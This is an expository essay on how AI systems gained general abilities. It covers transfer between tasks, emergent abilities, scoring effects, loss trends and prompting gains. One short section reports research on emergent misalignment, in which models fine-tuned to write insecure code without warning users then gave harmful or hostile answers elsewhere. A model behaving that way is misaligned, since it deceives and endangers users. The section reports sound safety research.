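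Developers also began to add other kinds of data. In May 2022 DeepMind presented Gato, a single network trained on 604 tasks, including playing video games, describing pictures, chatting and stacking blocks with a robot arm. DeepMind called it "a generalist agent". OpenAI's GPT-4 accepted images as well as text when it came out in March 2023, and Google announced Gemini that December as a model it had trained from the start on text, images, audio and video. A model trained only on text would not have learned to process images or sound, so this part of the models' breadth came from developers' choices about training data.

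From 2024, developers put more effort into reasoning and independent action. That September, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Aguirre, who treats full AGI as a combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence, wrote in March 2025 that autonomy was lagging behind. By then, major companies were putting vast resources into autonomy and had informally named 2025 the "year of the agent". They trained these agents to use software tools, check their own work and continue for many steps without help.

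Researchers also worked differently once they set out to create general technology. According to Wei, by 2024 they constantly needed new tests because a single model could do so many things.

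## Whether training on one task improves performance on others

Learning to predict text gave the GPT models abilities that nobody had designed individually. Researchers use the term "transfer" for cases where training on one task improves performance on another. If transfer is common, other narrow systems could also unexpectedly gain abilities beyond their original task, but if it is usually weak, the by-product view has only one exceptional case to support it. Game-playing systems are a good test because developers trained some of them to a very high level on almost nothing but the game.

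### Systems that stayed narrow

IBM built Deep Blue's knowledge of chess into its hardware. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) describes a machine with 480 chess chips that judged positions by about 8,000 features, such as king safety and pawn structure. The team added some of these features to fix specific problems from Deep Blue's 1996 match loss to Kasparov. They could not add features to a finished chip, and the machine did not learn new ones by playing. According to IBM's company history, also titled *Deep Blue*, the machine's architecture was later used in financial modelling and data mining. People reused the parallel computing design but not the chess knowledge, so this was transfer between engineering projects.

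IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, looked more promising because it worked with ordinary language. Soon afterwards, IBM announced that it would offer Watson for medical use, according to IEEE Spectrum's *IBM's Dr. Watson Will See You...Someday*. But Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care* reports that after nearly six years of development, the cancer-care version's recommendations still came entirely from people who laboriously told it how to treat particular kinds of patient, rather than from medical data. Slashdot's *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?*, which summarises a 2021 New York Times article, adds that Watson's leading scientist had warned IBM that his team had engineered it for the quiz show.

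Deep Blue and Watson depended heavily on hand-built parts, so their failure to broaden is weak evidence about systems that learn. OpenAI Five is a better test. It was a neural network with about 159 million parameters that learned the video game Dota 2 mainly by playing against itself for ten months. In April 2019 it beat the world champions, then won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public.

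Even within Dota 2, OpenAI Five could play only 17 of the game's 117 characters, and hand-written rules decided the order in which it bought equipment (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*). Whenever the game or the network's inputs changed, the team had to carry the old skills over through a process they called surgery. In the simplest case, they built a larger network that gave exactly the same outputs as the old one, then resumed training. The team performed surgery more than twenty times. It saved them from starting again, so skill did carry over between versions of one game, but only with a good deal of engineering.

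### One method, many games

Google DeepMind's game programs became more general in a different way. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero learned Go without using any human games. Later that year, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) presented AlphaZero, which used almost the same method for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). AlphaZero left out features that suited only Go, such as a trick that relied on the board looking the same when rotated.

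AlphaZero's network takes a position and produces two outputs: a probability for each move, p, and an estimate of the final result, v. A search then tries out promising moves and returns improved move probabilities, π. When the game ends with result z (+1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss), training adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c|θ|²

where Σ sums over the moves. The first term penalises wrong forecasts of the result. The second pushes the network's move probabilities towards those from the search, using the same kind of logarithmic penalty as next-token prediction. The last term keeps the weights, θ, from growing too large, and c sets its strength. Nothing in the formula is specific to chess or Go.

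AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the leading chess program, after four hours of training, and later played 100 games against it without losing. In shogi, it lost only eight of 100 games to Elmo, a champion program. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls AlphaZero the first demonstration that a game-playing approach could be both general and strong.

But Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each game, starting from random weights, so their general method produced three narrow systems. The chess network could not play shogi, and learning chess did not help another copy learn Go.

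AlphaZero's search used the rules of the game to work out what would follow each move. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, whose network instead learned to predict the rewards, good moves and likely results that planning requires. MuZero matched AlphaZero at the three board games and beat the previous best method on 42 of 57 Atari video games, but it still needed different weights for each game.

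### What Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about

In 2017, Yudkowsky and Hanson debated AlphaGo Zero as part of a longer argument about whether one AI system could suddenly pull far ahead of the rest of the world. Yudkowsky pointed out that DeepMind had discarded centuries of human knowledge about Go and got a stronger player. He also stressed how fast Go programs had improved. Within about two years, they had gone from losing to professionals to being far better than them, without improving their own design.

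Yudkowsky admitted that AlphaGo was clearly not a general AI and that Go is a closed system, in which a program can generate all the experience it needs. But he argued that if even this simple program could do without human knowledge, more general systems were unlikely to need a whole market of specialised suppliers.

Hanson compared AlphaGo Zero with older tools that also beat people at particular jobs. Programs sort lists far better than any person, and linear regression finds patterns in numbers that people would miss, yet these tools had not added up to anything like human-level AI. He saw no reason to think AlphaGo Zero was the last tool needed to get there. He thought the number of fields a system could handle mattered more than how fast it improved in one of them.

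AlphaGo Zero could not settle the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Hanson, but later events favoured each of them on a different point. One simple network design did turn out to serve many fields, as Yudkowsky expected and Hanson doubted, though it was the transformer rather than AlphaGo Zero's design. Language models became broad by training on the written record of human knowledge, the kind of resource that Hanson considered essential and AlphaGo Zero had managed without.

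### One network for 604 tasks

In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind tested whether a single set of weights could handle very different tasks. They converted text, images, button presses and the movements of robot joints into tokens, and trained Gato, a transformer with 1.2 billion parameters, to predict the text and the actions. Most of the example actions came from specialised systems that had each mastered one task. Gato reached at least half the expert score on more than 450 of the 604 tasks.

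A network could learn many tasks separately, without training on one improving its performance on another. To test for transfer, Reed and colleagues left four tasks out of the training data and measured how quickly a smaller version of Gato could learn them. Gato's input was too short for it to learn a new task from examples in its prompt, as GPT-3 could, so they fine-tuned it on a limited number of demonstrations. They compared models that had already trained on all the remaining data, only on related tasks, only on text and images, or not at all.

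| New task | Effect of training on everything else | Effect of training only on text and images |
|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | Best result | No benefit |
| Assembling parts with a simulated robot arm | Best result, by a smaller margin | Harmful |
| Collecting apples in a 3D world | No better than training on related tasks | Helpful |
| Boxing on an Atari console | Worse than no earlier training | Worse than no earlier training |

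Text and images helped only with the 3D world, perhaps because its scenes looked fairly natural. Boxing looked unlike anything else in the data.

Transfer was much stronger between similar tasks. In all of Gato's robot data, a real or simulated arm stacked a red block on a blue one. After training on 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, Gato succeeded 60% of the time, while a model trained only on those demonstrations succeeded once in 200 attempts.

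Reed and colleagues also trained a network of the same size only on Atari games. It beat the average person at 44 of them, compared with 23 for Gato. They had kept Gato small enough to control a robot in real time, and suggested that a larger version might do better. At that size, though, the tasks seem to have lost more from sharing the network's limited capacity than they gained from being trained together.

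### From mathematics to other subjects

Today's reasoning models provide a more relevant test. Developers train them heavily on mathematics and programming, because software can check the answers automatically. In a common version of this reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each problem. The training program gives each answer a reward r, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and compares it with the others:

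A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

If two of eight answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each right answer gets an A of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the steps in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. Some of these steps, such as checking a result or trying another approach, are useful far outside mathematics.

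The alternative is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce worked solutions, often written by a stronger model. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 publicly available reasoning models. Most that did well at mathematics had not improved in other areas, and the type of training predicted transfer better than the model's size or design did.

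To isolate that factor, they trained the same base model, Qwen3-14B, on the same mathematics problems in both ways. The table gives average scores on four tests of each kind.

| Tests | Base model | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning, such as science, planning and code | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Other tasks, such as conversation and following instructions | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

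(The paper prints 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores average 51.0.)

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both taught the model mathematics and improved its other reasoning, but supervised fine-tuning made it much worse at tasks that don't involve reasoning. On a test of following instructions, for example, its score fell from 69.2 to 42.3 after supervised fine-tuning but was 70.0 after reinforcement learning. Huan and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning changed the model's token probabilities much less. This makes sense, because reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers.

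The gains were uneven, however. Huan and colleagues measure transfer by dividing the average relative gain on other tests by the average relative gain in mathematics. This index was about 80% for other reasoning tests, but most of that came from one planning test, on which the base model scored 10.7 and the trained model scored 65.4. The score on medical questions rose only from 37.6 to 40.2.

### How much the type of training matters

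Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) challenged the idea that reinforcement learning generalises while supervised fine-tuning memorises. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, they argued that earlier comparisons were unfair because reinforcement learning typically used eight attempts at each problem, whereas supervised fine-tuning used one correct solution.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning task. Reinforcement learning raised its average score on these tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised fine-tuning did worse with one solution per problem, but caught up when the researchers gave it as many attempts as reinforcement learning had used, about 138,000, even though about 98,000 of these had wrong final answers. Many of the wrong attempts may still have contained useful steps. Supervised fine-tuning did best, and beat reinforcement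 learning, when 90% of the examples came from the model already trained by reinforcement learning and 10% from a larger model.

So the method matters less than Huan and colleagues' results suggest, but reinforcement learning had produced most of the best examples. Some of the improvement may be superficial. The base model scored 9.2 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge with up to ten choices per question, which is no better than guessing. Its rise to 45.7 after reinforcement learning on mathematics probably came partly from learning to give answers in the expected form.

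Two other experiments suggest that reinforcement learning is what improves performance on other tasks. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026), a model that learned to solve artificial reasoning problems also improved on other tests. It did not improve on them when the researchers fine-tuned it on 100,000 correct proofs or gave it rewards unrelated to correctness, so mere exposure to the problems does not explain the improvement. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes a model that learned to find counterexamples to mathematical statements. Its score on ordinary school mathematics problems was 83% at the start, 82% after supervised fine-tuning and 88% after reinforcement learning.

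Reinforcement learning on one task does not guarantee improvement on others either. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma-3-12B on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse.

Their explanation is that training changes which strategies a model prefers. In the limiting case of their theory, the model drops every strategy that the training problems did not favour and keeps its old preferences among the rest:

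new probability of a favoured strategy = old probability / total old probability of all favoured strategies

Suppose a model chooses algebra half the time, exhaustive search 30% of the time and a rough estimate 20% of the time, and mathematics training keeps only the first two, in the same proportion. The probability of algebra rises to 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%, and that of a rough estimate falls to zero. The model then improves on new tasks that need algebra but fails those that need a rough estimate. Real training is less extreme, but Cheng and colleagues found that Qwen used an average of 2.66 strategies per question after training, down from 3.24. However, about an eighth of the trained model's answers used a strategy that the original model had not used in 16 attempts.

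### How far the gains reach

Gains carry over most reliably between mathematics and programming. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, by reinforcement learning on 5,000 mathematics problems. Its score on HumanEval, a programming test, rose from 58.5% to 82.9%. Its win rate on a test of open-ended conversation, judged by another AI model, rose from 4.3% to 29.9%. The same model reached 61.2% when trained on conversation instead, so training on mathematics produced less than half the gain of training on conversation directly.

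Training on conversation also improved mathematics. It raised the score on a standard set of competition problems from 71.6% to 79.2%, compared with 79.8% for training on mathematics itself. Most of the gain came within the first 1,000 prompts. Better formatting explains little of it, because the share of answers with faulty reasoning fell from 26.6% to 20.0%. The model had probably learned the mathematics in pre-training, since 1,000 mostly conversational prompts are unlikely to have taught it so much. The later training probably made it use that knowledge more reliably, as the by-product view predicts.

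Tasks that depend on knowledge benefit much less. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) compares models trained on mathematics, code or both, and reports average gains of 11.08 percentage points in mathematics and 5.82 in code, but a loss of 0.27 on knowledge-heavy tasks. Solving equations cannot teach a model which drugs interact or what a statute says. Training on knowledge-heavy reasoning, however, did improve performance in mathematics and code. Transfer also varies among technical subjects. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which calculates guaranteed minimum scores, ranks mathematics as the best source of transfer and database queries as the most isolated subject.

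### Narrow training that changes behaviour widely

Training on a narrow task can also have unwanted effects on a model's behavior elsewhere. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write code with security holes without warning the user. The models then gave harmful or hostile answers to some questions unrelated to programming, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment. It largely disappeared when the users in the training examples had a legitimate reason to ask for insecure code, such as a class on computer security. The models therefore seem to have learned something about the intentions behind the code as well as the code itself.

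*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that emergent misalignment is broad but uneven, affecting some questions much more than others. The model's internal activity before the narrow fine-tuning partly predicted which questions these would be. The fine-tuning also shifted that activity in similar directions for the training prompts and the unrelated questions. Both findings suggest that the model uses some of the same internal processes for very different subjects, so changing them for one subject affects the others.

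Training on less obviously harmful data can also have side effects. According to *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), supervised fine-tuning on long worked solutions can improve reasoning in other subjects while making a model less safe.

A model that gives malicious advice after being fine-tuned to write insecure code could already have produced such advice, and the fine-tuning only made it more likely to do so. Emergent misalignment is therefore evidence for one part of the by-product view, that developers can't easily confine the effects of narrow training, but not that narrow training makes a system more capable.

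### What makes transfer wide

Whether training on one task improves performance on others seems to depend most on the starting model. AlphaZero's networks started from random weights and learned one game each, while the reasoning models had already learned from a huge range of text. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) compares six subjects and reports that performance in mathematics, code and science, which are common in pre-training data, readily improves when the model trains on other subjects. The starting model's strength also matters. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, stronger models learned from a toy arithmetic game to go back and correct their mistakes, and did the same on other tasks, while weaker models only learned to write longer answers.

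With a good starting model, even very narrow training can improve performance in a distant subject. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) further trained a 7-billion-parameter language model only on logic puzzles. The share of hard mathematics problems it solved at least once in repeated attempts rose from 16% to 36%.

Varied data also help, but only if the tasks have something in common. Training Gato on text and images did little to improve its performance on most control tasks. In Hou and colleagues' experiments, larger training sets contained more of the rare ways of solving a problem, and a model trained on them used these methods more often on other subjects. The third factor is the type of training. Training with rewards for correct answers tends to preserve what a model already knows, and supervised fine-tuning can do nearly as well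 with enough examples similar to the model's own writing.

This evidence gives the by-product view mixed support. Training on one task can improve performance on others, sometimes by a lot, but the clearest cases come from models that pre-training had already made broad. Systems that began with one narrow task and narrow data stayed narrow, even when they became the best in the world at that task. A company that trains a language model only on mathematics in 2026 may be surprised by how much the model improves at other tasks, but the model was already general before that training.

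## Whether new abilities appear suddenly as models grow

Language models get most of their breadth from pre-training, so the by-product view depends on how new abilities arrive as developers pre-train larger models. Informed people can foresee general ability if each ability is noticeable early and grows slowly, but if abilities appear without warning, even the developer may not know what its next model will be able to do.

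### Emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. Typically, the smaller models score no better than random guessing, and at some size the score rises well above that. Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted the rise.

One of their examples is a test of adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones. GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) gives GPT-3's scores for three-digit addition alone. Every model with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 1%, while the model with 13 billion scored 8% and the one with 175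 billion scored 80%.

Another example is TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering made up of questions chosen because GPT-3 was likely to get them wrong. No version of GPT-3 beat random guessing. Neither did DeepMind's Gopher models, except the largest, which had 280 billion parameters and scored more than 20% above chance.

When scores stay flat as models grow, experts can also misjudge what the models lack. On a test of word meanings in context, the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one example. Brown and colleagues suspected that the network design or next-token prediction was the cause, and suggested training a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without any such change.

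The size at which an ability appears is not fixed, however. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, although GPT-3 and LaMDA models more than twice as large had not. They suggest that PaLM may have had better data, including more computer code. Google researchers first found that fine-tuning on instructions harmed models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only much larger ones. Other researchers soon got a similar benefit in a model with 11 billion parameters.

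### Predictable averages, unpredictable parts

Although particular abilities are hard to forecast, Ganguli and colleagues stress that a model's overall loss is very predictable. If developers increase the model's size, its data and its computing power in the right proportions, the loss follows a power law:

L = a × C^(−b)

Here C is the computing power used in training, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from smaller models. If b were 0.05, for example, ten times the computing power would always cut the loss by about 11%. This regularity makes it less risky to pay for a very large model, even though the developer doesn't know exactly what it will be able to do.

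The loss is an average over all kinds of text, and any single task is a tiny part of it. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to weather forecasting, where the average for a season is easier to predict than the weather on a given day. Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters all scored below 30% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects on which guessing would give 25%. The full-sized model scored 60%.

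A smooth average can consist entirely of sudden steps. Suppose a skill affects one token in 10,000, and the probability a model gives to the right token jumps from 1% to 99%. The loss on those tokens falls by about 4.6, but the average loss falls by only 0.00046. If 300 such skills arrived at different times during a year, the average would fall by about 0.14 and the curve would look smooth. Branwen suspects that real loss curves are smooth for this reason.

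### How scoring can create a jump

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of the reported jumps came from the way researchers scored the models. An exact-match test gives credit only for a completely correct answer. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, its chance of getting all n tokens right is

score = pⁿ

The table shows what happens with a five-token answer.

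| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per token | Chance of getting all five right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.03% |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 3% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 59% |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 90% |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.2 to 0.5 produces the biggest fall in loss but adds only three percentage points to the exact-match score. Raising it from 0.9 to 0.98 adds 31 points, though the loss barely changes. Someone who saw only the last column would think the model had suddenly learned the task. Longer answers exaggerate the effect. With 20 tokens, accuracies of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.98 give scores of about one in a million, 12% and 67%.

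The same calculation changes how GPT-3's addition scores look. If every answer had three digits and errors were independent, a score of 1% would mean the model got about 22% of digits right, roughly twice the rate of guessing. Scores of 8% and 80% would mean it got 43% and 93% of digits right. The improvement between 13 and 175 billion parameters is still big, but a model that seemed unable to add might already have been learning.

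When Schaeffer and colleagues replotted results with finer measures, most of the jumps disappeared. Accuracy rose sharply, while the loss and the probabilities of individual tokens changed smoothly and predictably, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Schaeffer's team also produced apparent jumps in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, just by choosing a suitable score. They allowed that some real discontinuities might exist, according to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025).

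### Jumps that better scoring does not remove

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem. On six tasks with apparent jumps, they found that the loss was already improving in small models whose scores were still flat. They considered this an incomplete explanation, because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice tests, where a model picks one option and doesn't have to get a sequence of tokens right.

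Multiple-choice scoring can create jumps too, though. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 24% may get no credit, and at 26% it may get full credit. To see whether this was the cause, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, rescored models on MMLU and a similar Chinese test with two continuous measures. One was simply the probability of the correct answer. The other was the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth:

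Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ (yᵢⱼ − ŷᵢⱼ)²

Here N is the number of questions, ŷᵢⱼ is the probability that the model gives option j of question i, and yᵢⱼ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better. A model that gives each of four options 25% scores 0.75, while one that gives the correct option 70% and the others 10% each scores 0.12. Performance on both measures, and on ordinary accuracy, began to improve only when the pre-training loss fell below a certain level, so Schaeffer's explanation does not cover every case.

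*Evidence of Phase Transitions* also reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, jump at the same time in small models. This is some evidence that a network can reorganise abruptly. But the measures describe the text the models produce, so we can infer little from the result about how a large model acquires a useful skill.

A sudden jump in a model's test results can matter even if it comes entirely from how the test is scored. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, raises the question of whether an ability should count as emergent if it looks sudden on a pass-or-fail test and gradual on a finer one. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) suggests that the answer depends partly on what it takes to master the task. Someone who asks for a bank balance needs every digit to be correct, and a program with one wrong symbol may not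 run. For these users, a model that gets 90% of tokens right is often useless, so gradual improvement to nearly 100% can make it suddenly useful.

### Branwen's challenge

A smooth curve drawn after the fact is also not a forecast, as Branwen argued in an online discussion in late 2021. Another participant, defending Christiano's gradual picture of progress, had pointed out that GPT-3 was only a year or two ahead of the trend in predicting a standard collection of text. Branwen replied that nobody had known what that improvement would bring. People who extended the trend could not say how far the prediction error had to fall before a model would begin to learn from examples in its prompt, or become able to break into computers. Branwen challenged them to name what the best models would be able to do in just two years.

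Yudkowsky sided with Branwen and cared about smooth loss curves only if they had a known connection to questions like these. Christiano replied that he was willing to forecast benchmark scores, revenue and the jobs AI would do, and that if Yudkowsky cared about something else, he should propose a way to measure it. Christiano also doubted that Yudkowsky could forecast any of these quantities. Yudkowsky then asked Christiano for milestones over the next five years, though he admitted the demand seemed unfair.

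Christiano's offer is reasonable for abilities that already have a test. Researchers can plot the scores, choose a finer measure if necessary and extend the line. Branwen's challenge is about abilities that nobody has thought of testing, and the evidence so far supports Branwen on those. OpenAI's 2019 list of expected uses, for example, left out programming. But the challenge doesn't show that abilities arrive suddenly, because an ability can grow gradually through several models and still surprise people when somebody first tries it.

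### Attempts to forecast particular abilities

Du and colleagues define emergent abilities by pre-training loss rather than model size. They call an ability emergent if models have it only once their loss falls below a threshold. They found that models with the same loss performed about equally well whatever their size, if they shared the same data and network design. This makes loss a better guide than size, because developers can predict it before they train a large model. Still, researchers can locate the threshold for an ability only after some model has crossed it.

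In 2024 Charlie Snell and colleagues tried to predict the level of general capability at which models gain an ability. They fine-tuned small models on examples of a task the models could not yet do. The fine-tuned models began to succeed at a lower level of general capability than models that had only a prompt, and more examples lowered that level further. By repeating this with different amounts of data, the researchers could estimate the threshold with no fine-tuning examples. In some cases they correctly predicted whether models trained with up to four times as much computing power would have the ability. The method forecasts only a short way ahead, and it requires someone to suspect the ability and collect examples of it.

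Luck in training complicates all such forecasts. Rosie Zhao and colleagues showed in 2025 that models differing only in their random starting conditions can split into two groups, one that learns a task and one that doesn't. As the models grow, the share that succeed may rise gradually. Suppose 20% of training runs succeed at one size and 60% at a larger size. A developer who trains one model at each size has a 48% chance of seeing the small one fail and the large one succeed, which would look like a threshold. Companies rarely train their largest models more than once, so they can't easily tell a threshold from a lucky run.

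### The fall in loss in 2026

The best public record of pre-training is the set of losses that OpenAI published in November 2026 for 13 models it has trained since GPT-3.5. Each loss is an average penalty in natural logarithms, also known as log-perplexity. Perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, measures how uncertain a model is. GPT-3.5's loss of 0.99 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.7, as if the model were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens each time. A loss of 0.76 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.1.

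Cotra and Denain date the start of the sevenfold acceleration to February 2026. Pre-training had changed very little before then. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, which OpenAI had released almost three years earlier. The loss began to fall substantially only with GPT-5.3.

The LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for about two years. Around March 2026 it completed a model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming together. OpenAI could then quickly train several larger models with the computing power it had built up during those years. If this is right, much of the steep fall in loss was catching up, and it would be a mistake to expect the same pace to continue. From GPT-3.5 to the model at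 0.76, the loss fell by 0.23 in roughly four years, or about 0.06 a year. At that pace, reaching 0.70 would take about a year, rather than the five months that the 2026 pace implies.

Part of the acceleration could also come from how it was measured. OpenAI admits that it tested the models on a small amount of text, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures may not allow for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. Suppose one model splits a line of code into ten tokens with a loss of 1.0 each, and another splits the same line into eight tokens and predicts it equally well. Both have a total loss of 10, but the second has a higher loss per token, 1.25. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, and thinks the data make it more likely that AI progress is accelerating.

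Another criticism is that OpenAI used only code, which developers have increasingly emphasised in training. Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* suggests that this matters little. Ivanov measured the loss of 19 open-weight models on code, web pages and other text, adjusting for the different ways they divide text into tokens, and found similar results for all three.

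### Why loss does not say which skills come next

Raschka notes that log-perplexity measures prediction, not success at tasks, although he finds it fascinating how closely the two still correlate. But Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same pre-training loss, yet capability scores of 127 and 149. Lorica attributes much of this gain, one of the largest of the period, to reinforcement learning.

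The opposite happened in 2026, when the decline in loss sped up sevenfold but broader measures of capability kept to their earlier trends. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis about the gap. Models may differ in how well they use additional output, so a better predictor does not always gain as much from writing a longer answer.

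Ivanov estimated how much of the progress happens without any change in loss. He fitted a formula that uses a reasoning model's loss and release date to predict its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52% of that pace would remain without any improvement in prediction. The uncertainty range is wide, from 35% to 75%, and Ivanov is not sure that the result applies to the leading companies' private models. Still, it suggests that pre-training and everything developers do afterwards matter about equally.

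Loss is therefore more useful for forecasting a model's general strength than its particular skills. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training, but points out that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Even before that stage, the relation between loss and skills is known only in hindsight. When OpenAI published its chart, Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

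Pachocki has since come closer than most to meeting Branwen's challenge. Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in AI training methods could come as early as 2027, with AI itself contributing. People will be able to check this forecast because it includes a field and a date. But it is less specific than a forecast of a particular ability, and Pachocki made it after models had already begun to produce important results in mathematics.

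The arithmetic of the five-token answer also applies to human-level AI. Grace and colleagues' definition requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people, so it is a pass-or-fail test over thousands of tasks. AI could go from mastering half of them to mastering 99% and still fail. It would pass only when it mastered the last task, which might be minor. People who use a definition this strict should expect human-level AI to seem to arrive suddenly even if progress is steady, while anyone who tracks the share of tasks AI can do would see it coming for years.

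## How abilities are added to a finished model

A forecast based on pre-training can also miss abilities that people add after a developer finishes training a model. They may word their requests differently, train the model a little further, connect it to tools or let it use more computation on each answer. Some of these changes have brought out abilities the developers had neither planned nor noticed.

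### Step-by-step prompting

When a language model writes out its working before answering a problem, each result becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next token. To multiply 17 by 24, for example, it can write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, and then it only has to add the two results. If it answers immediately, it has to get the product right without those intermediate steps.

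In the summer of 2020, players of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game that ran on GPT-3, found that a character was more likely to solve an arithmetic problem when asked to explain each step. In 2021, the researchers Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell suggested adding a sentence to the prompt about splitting the problem into steps, but they did not measure how much it helped. Early the next year, Jason Wei and other Google researchers put worked solutions in the prompt as examples, which more than tripled the score of Google's PaLM on a set of school mathematics problems.

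Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, showed that the examples were not essential. They added "Let's think step by step" after each question, let the model write its reasoning, and then prompted it again for the final answer. On MultiArith, a test of multi-step arithmetic problems, this raised an InstructGPT model's score from 17.7% to 78.7%. With eight solved examples in the prompt instead, the model scored 33.8% when the examples gave only the answers and 93.0% when they also showed the working.

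The wording mattered. "Let's think" alone gave 57.5%, and "Abrakadabra!" gave 15.5%, slightly worse than adding nothing. The method did not help with common-sense questions or one-step arithmetic, and it did not work on small models.

The added sentence contains no mathematics, and Kojima and colleagues point out that OpenAI had not specially engineered the model for multi-step reasoning. The model could evidently already solve most of these problems, but the usual way of testing it didn't show this. With ordinary prompts, scores stayed nearly flat as models grew, but with the added sentence they rose steeply. The point at which an ability seems to emerge may therefore depend partly on when somebody finds the right prompt.

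### Measuring the gain in training computation

Sixty points on an arithmetic test are hard to compare with, say, five points on a programming test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore converted such improvements into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It measures how much more computation developers would have needed in training to get the same improvement without the new technique:

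compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Here C is the computation used to train the model, and C′ is the training computation that a model without the technique would need to reach the score this model gets with the technique.

Google trained PaLM models with 62 billion and 540 billion parameters on the same amount of text, so the larger model took about 9 times as much computation to train. On a set of school mathematics problems, step-by-step prompting improved the smaller model by more than switching to the larger model did. For these problems, the prompting was therefore equivalent to increasing training computation by a factor of at least about 9.

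Sometimes no model has the right score, so the researchers have to interpolate. In one case, 200 times as much training computation raised a mathematics score by 20 points, while a better way of checking solutions raised it by 8 points. If each doubling of computation adds the same number of points, the better checking is equivalent to using 200^(8/20), or about 8, times as much training computation.

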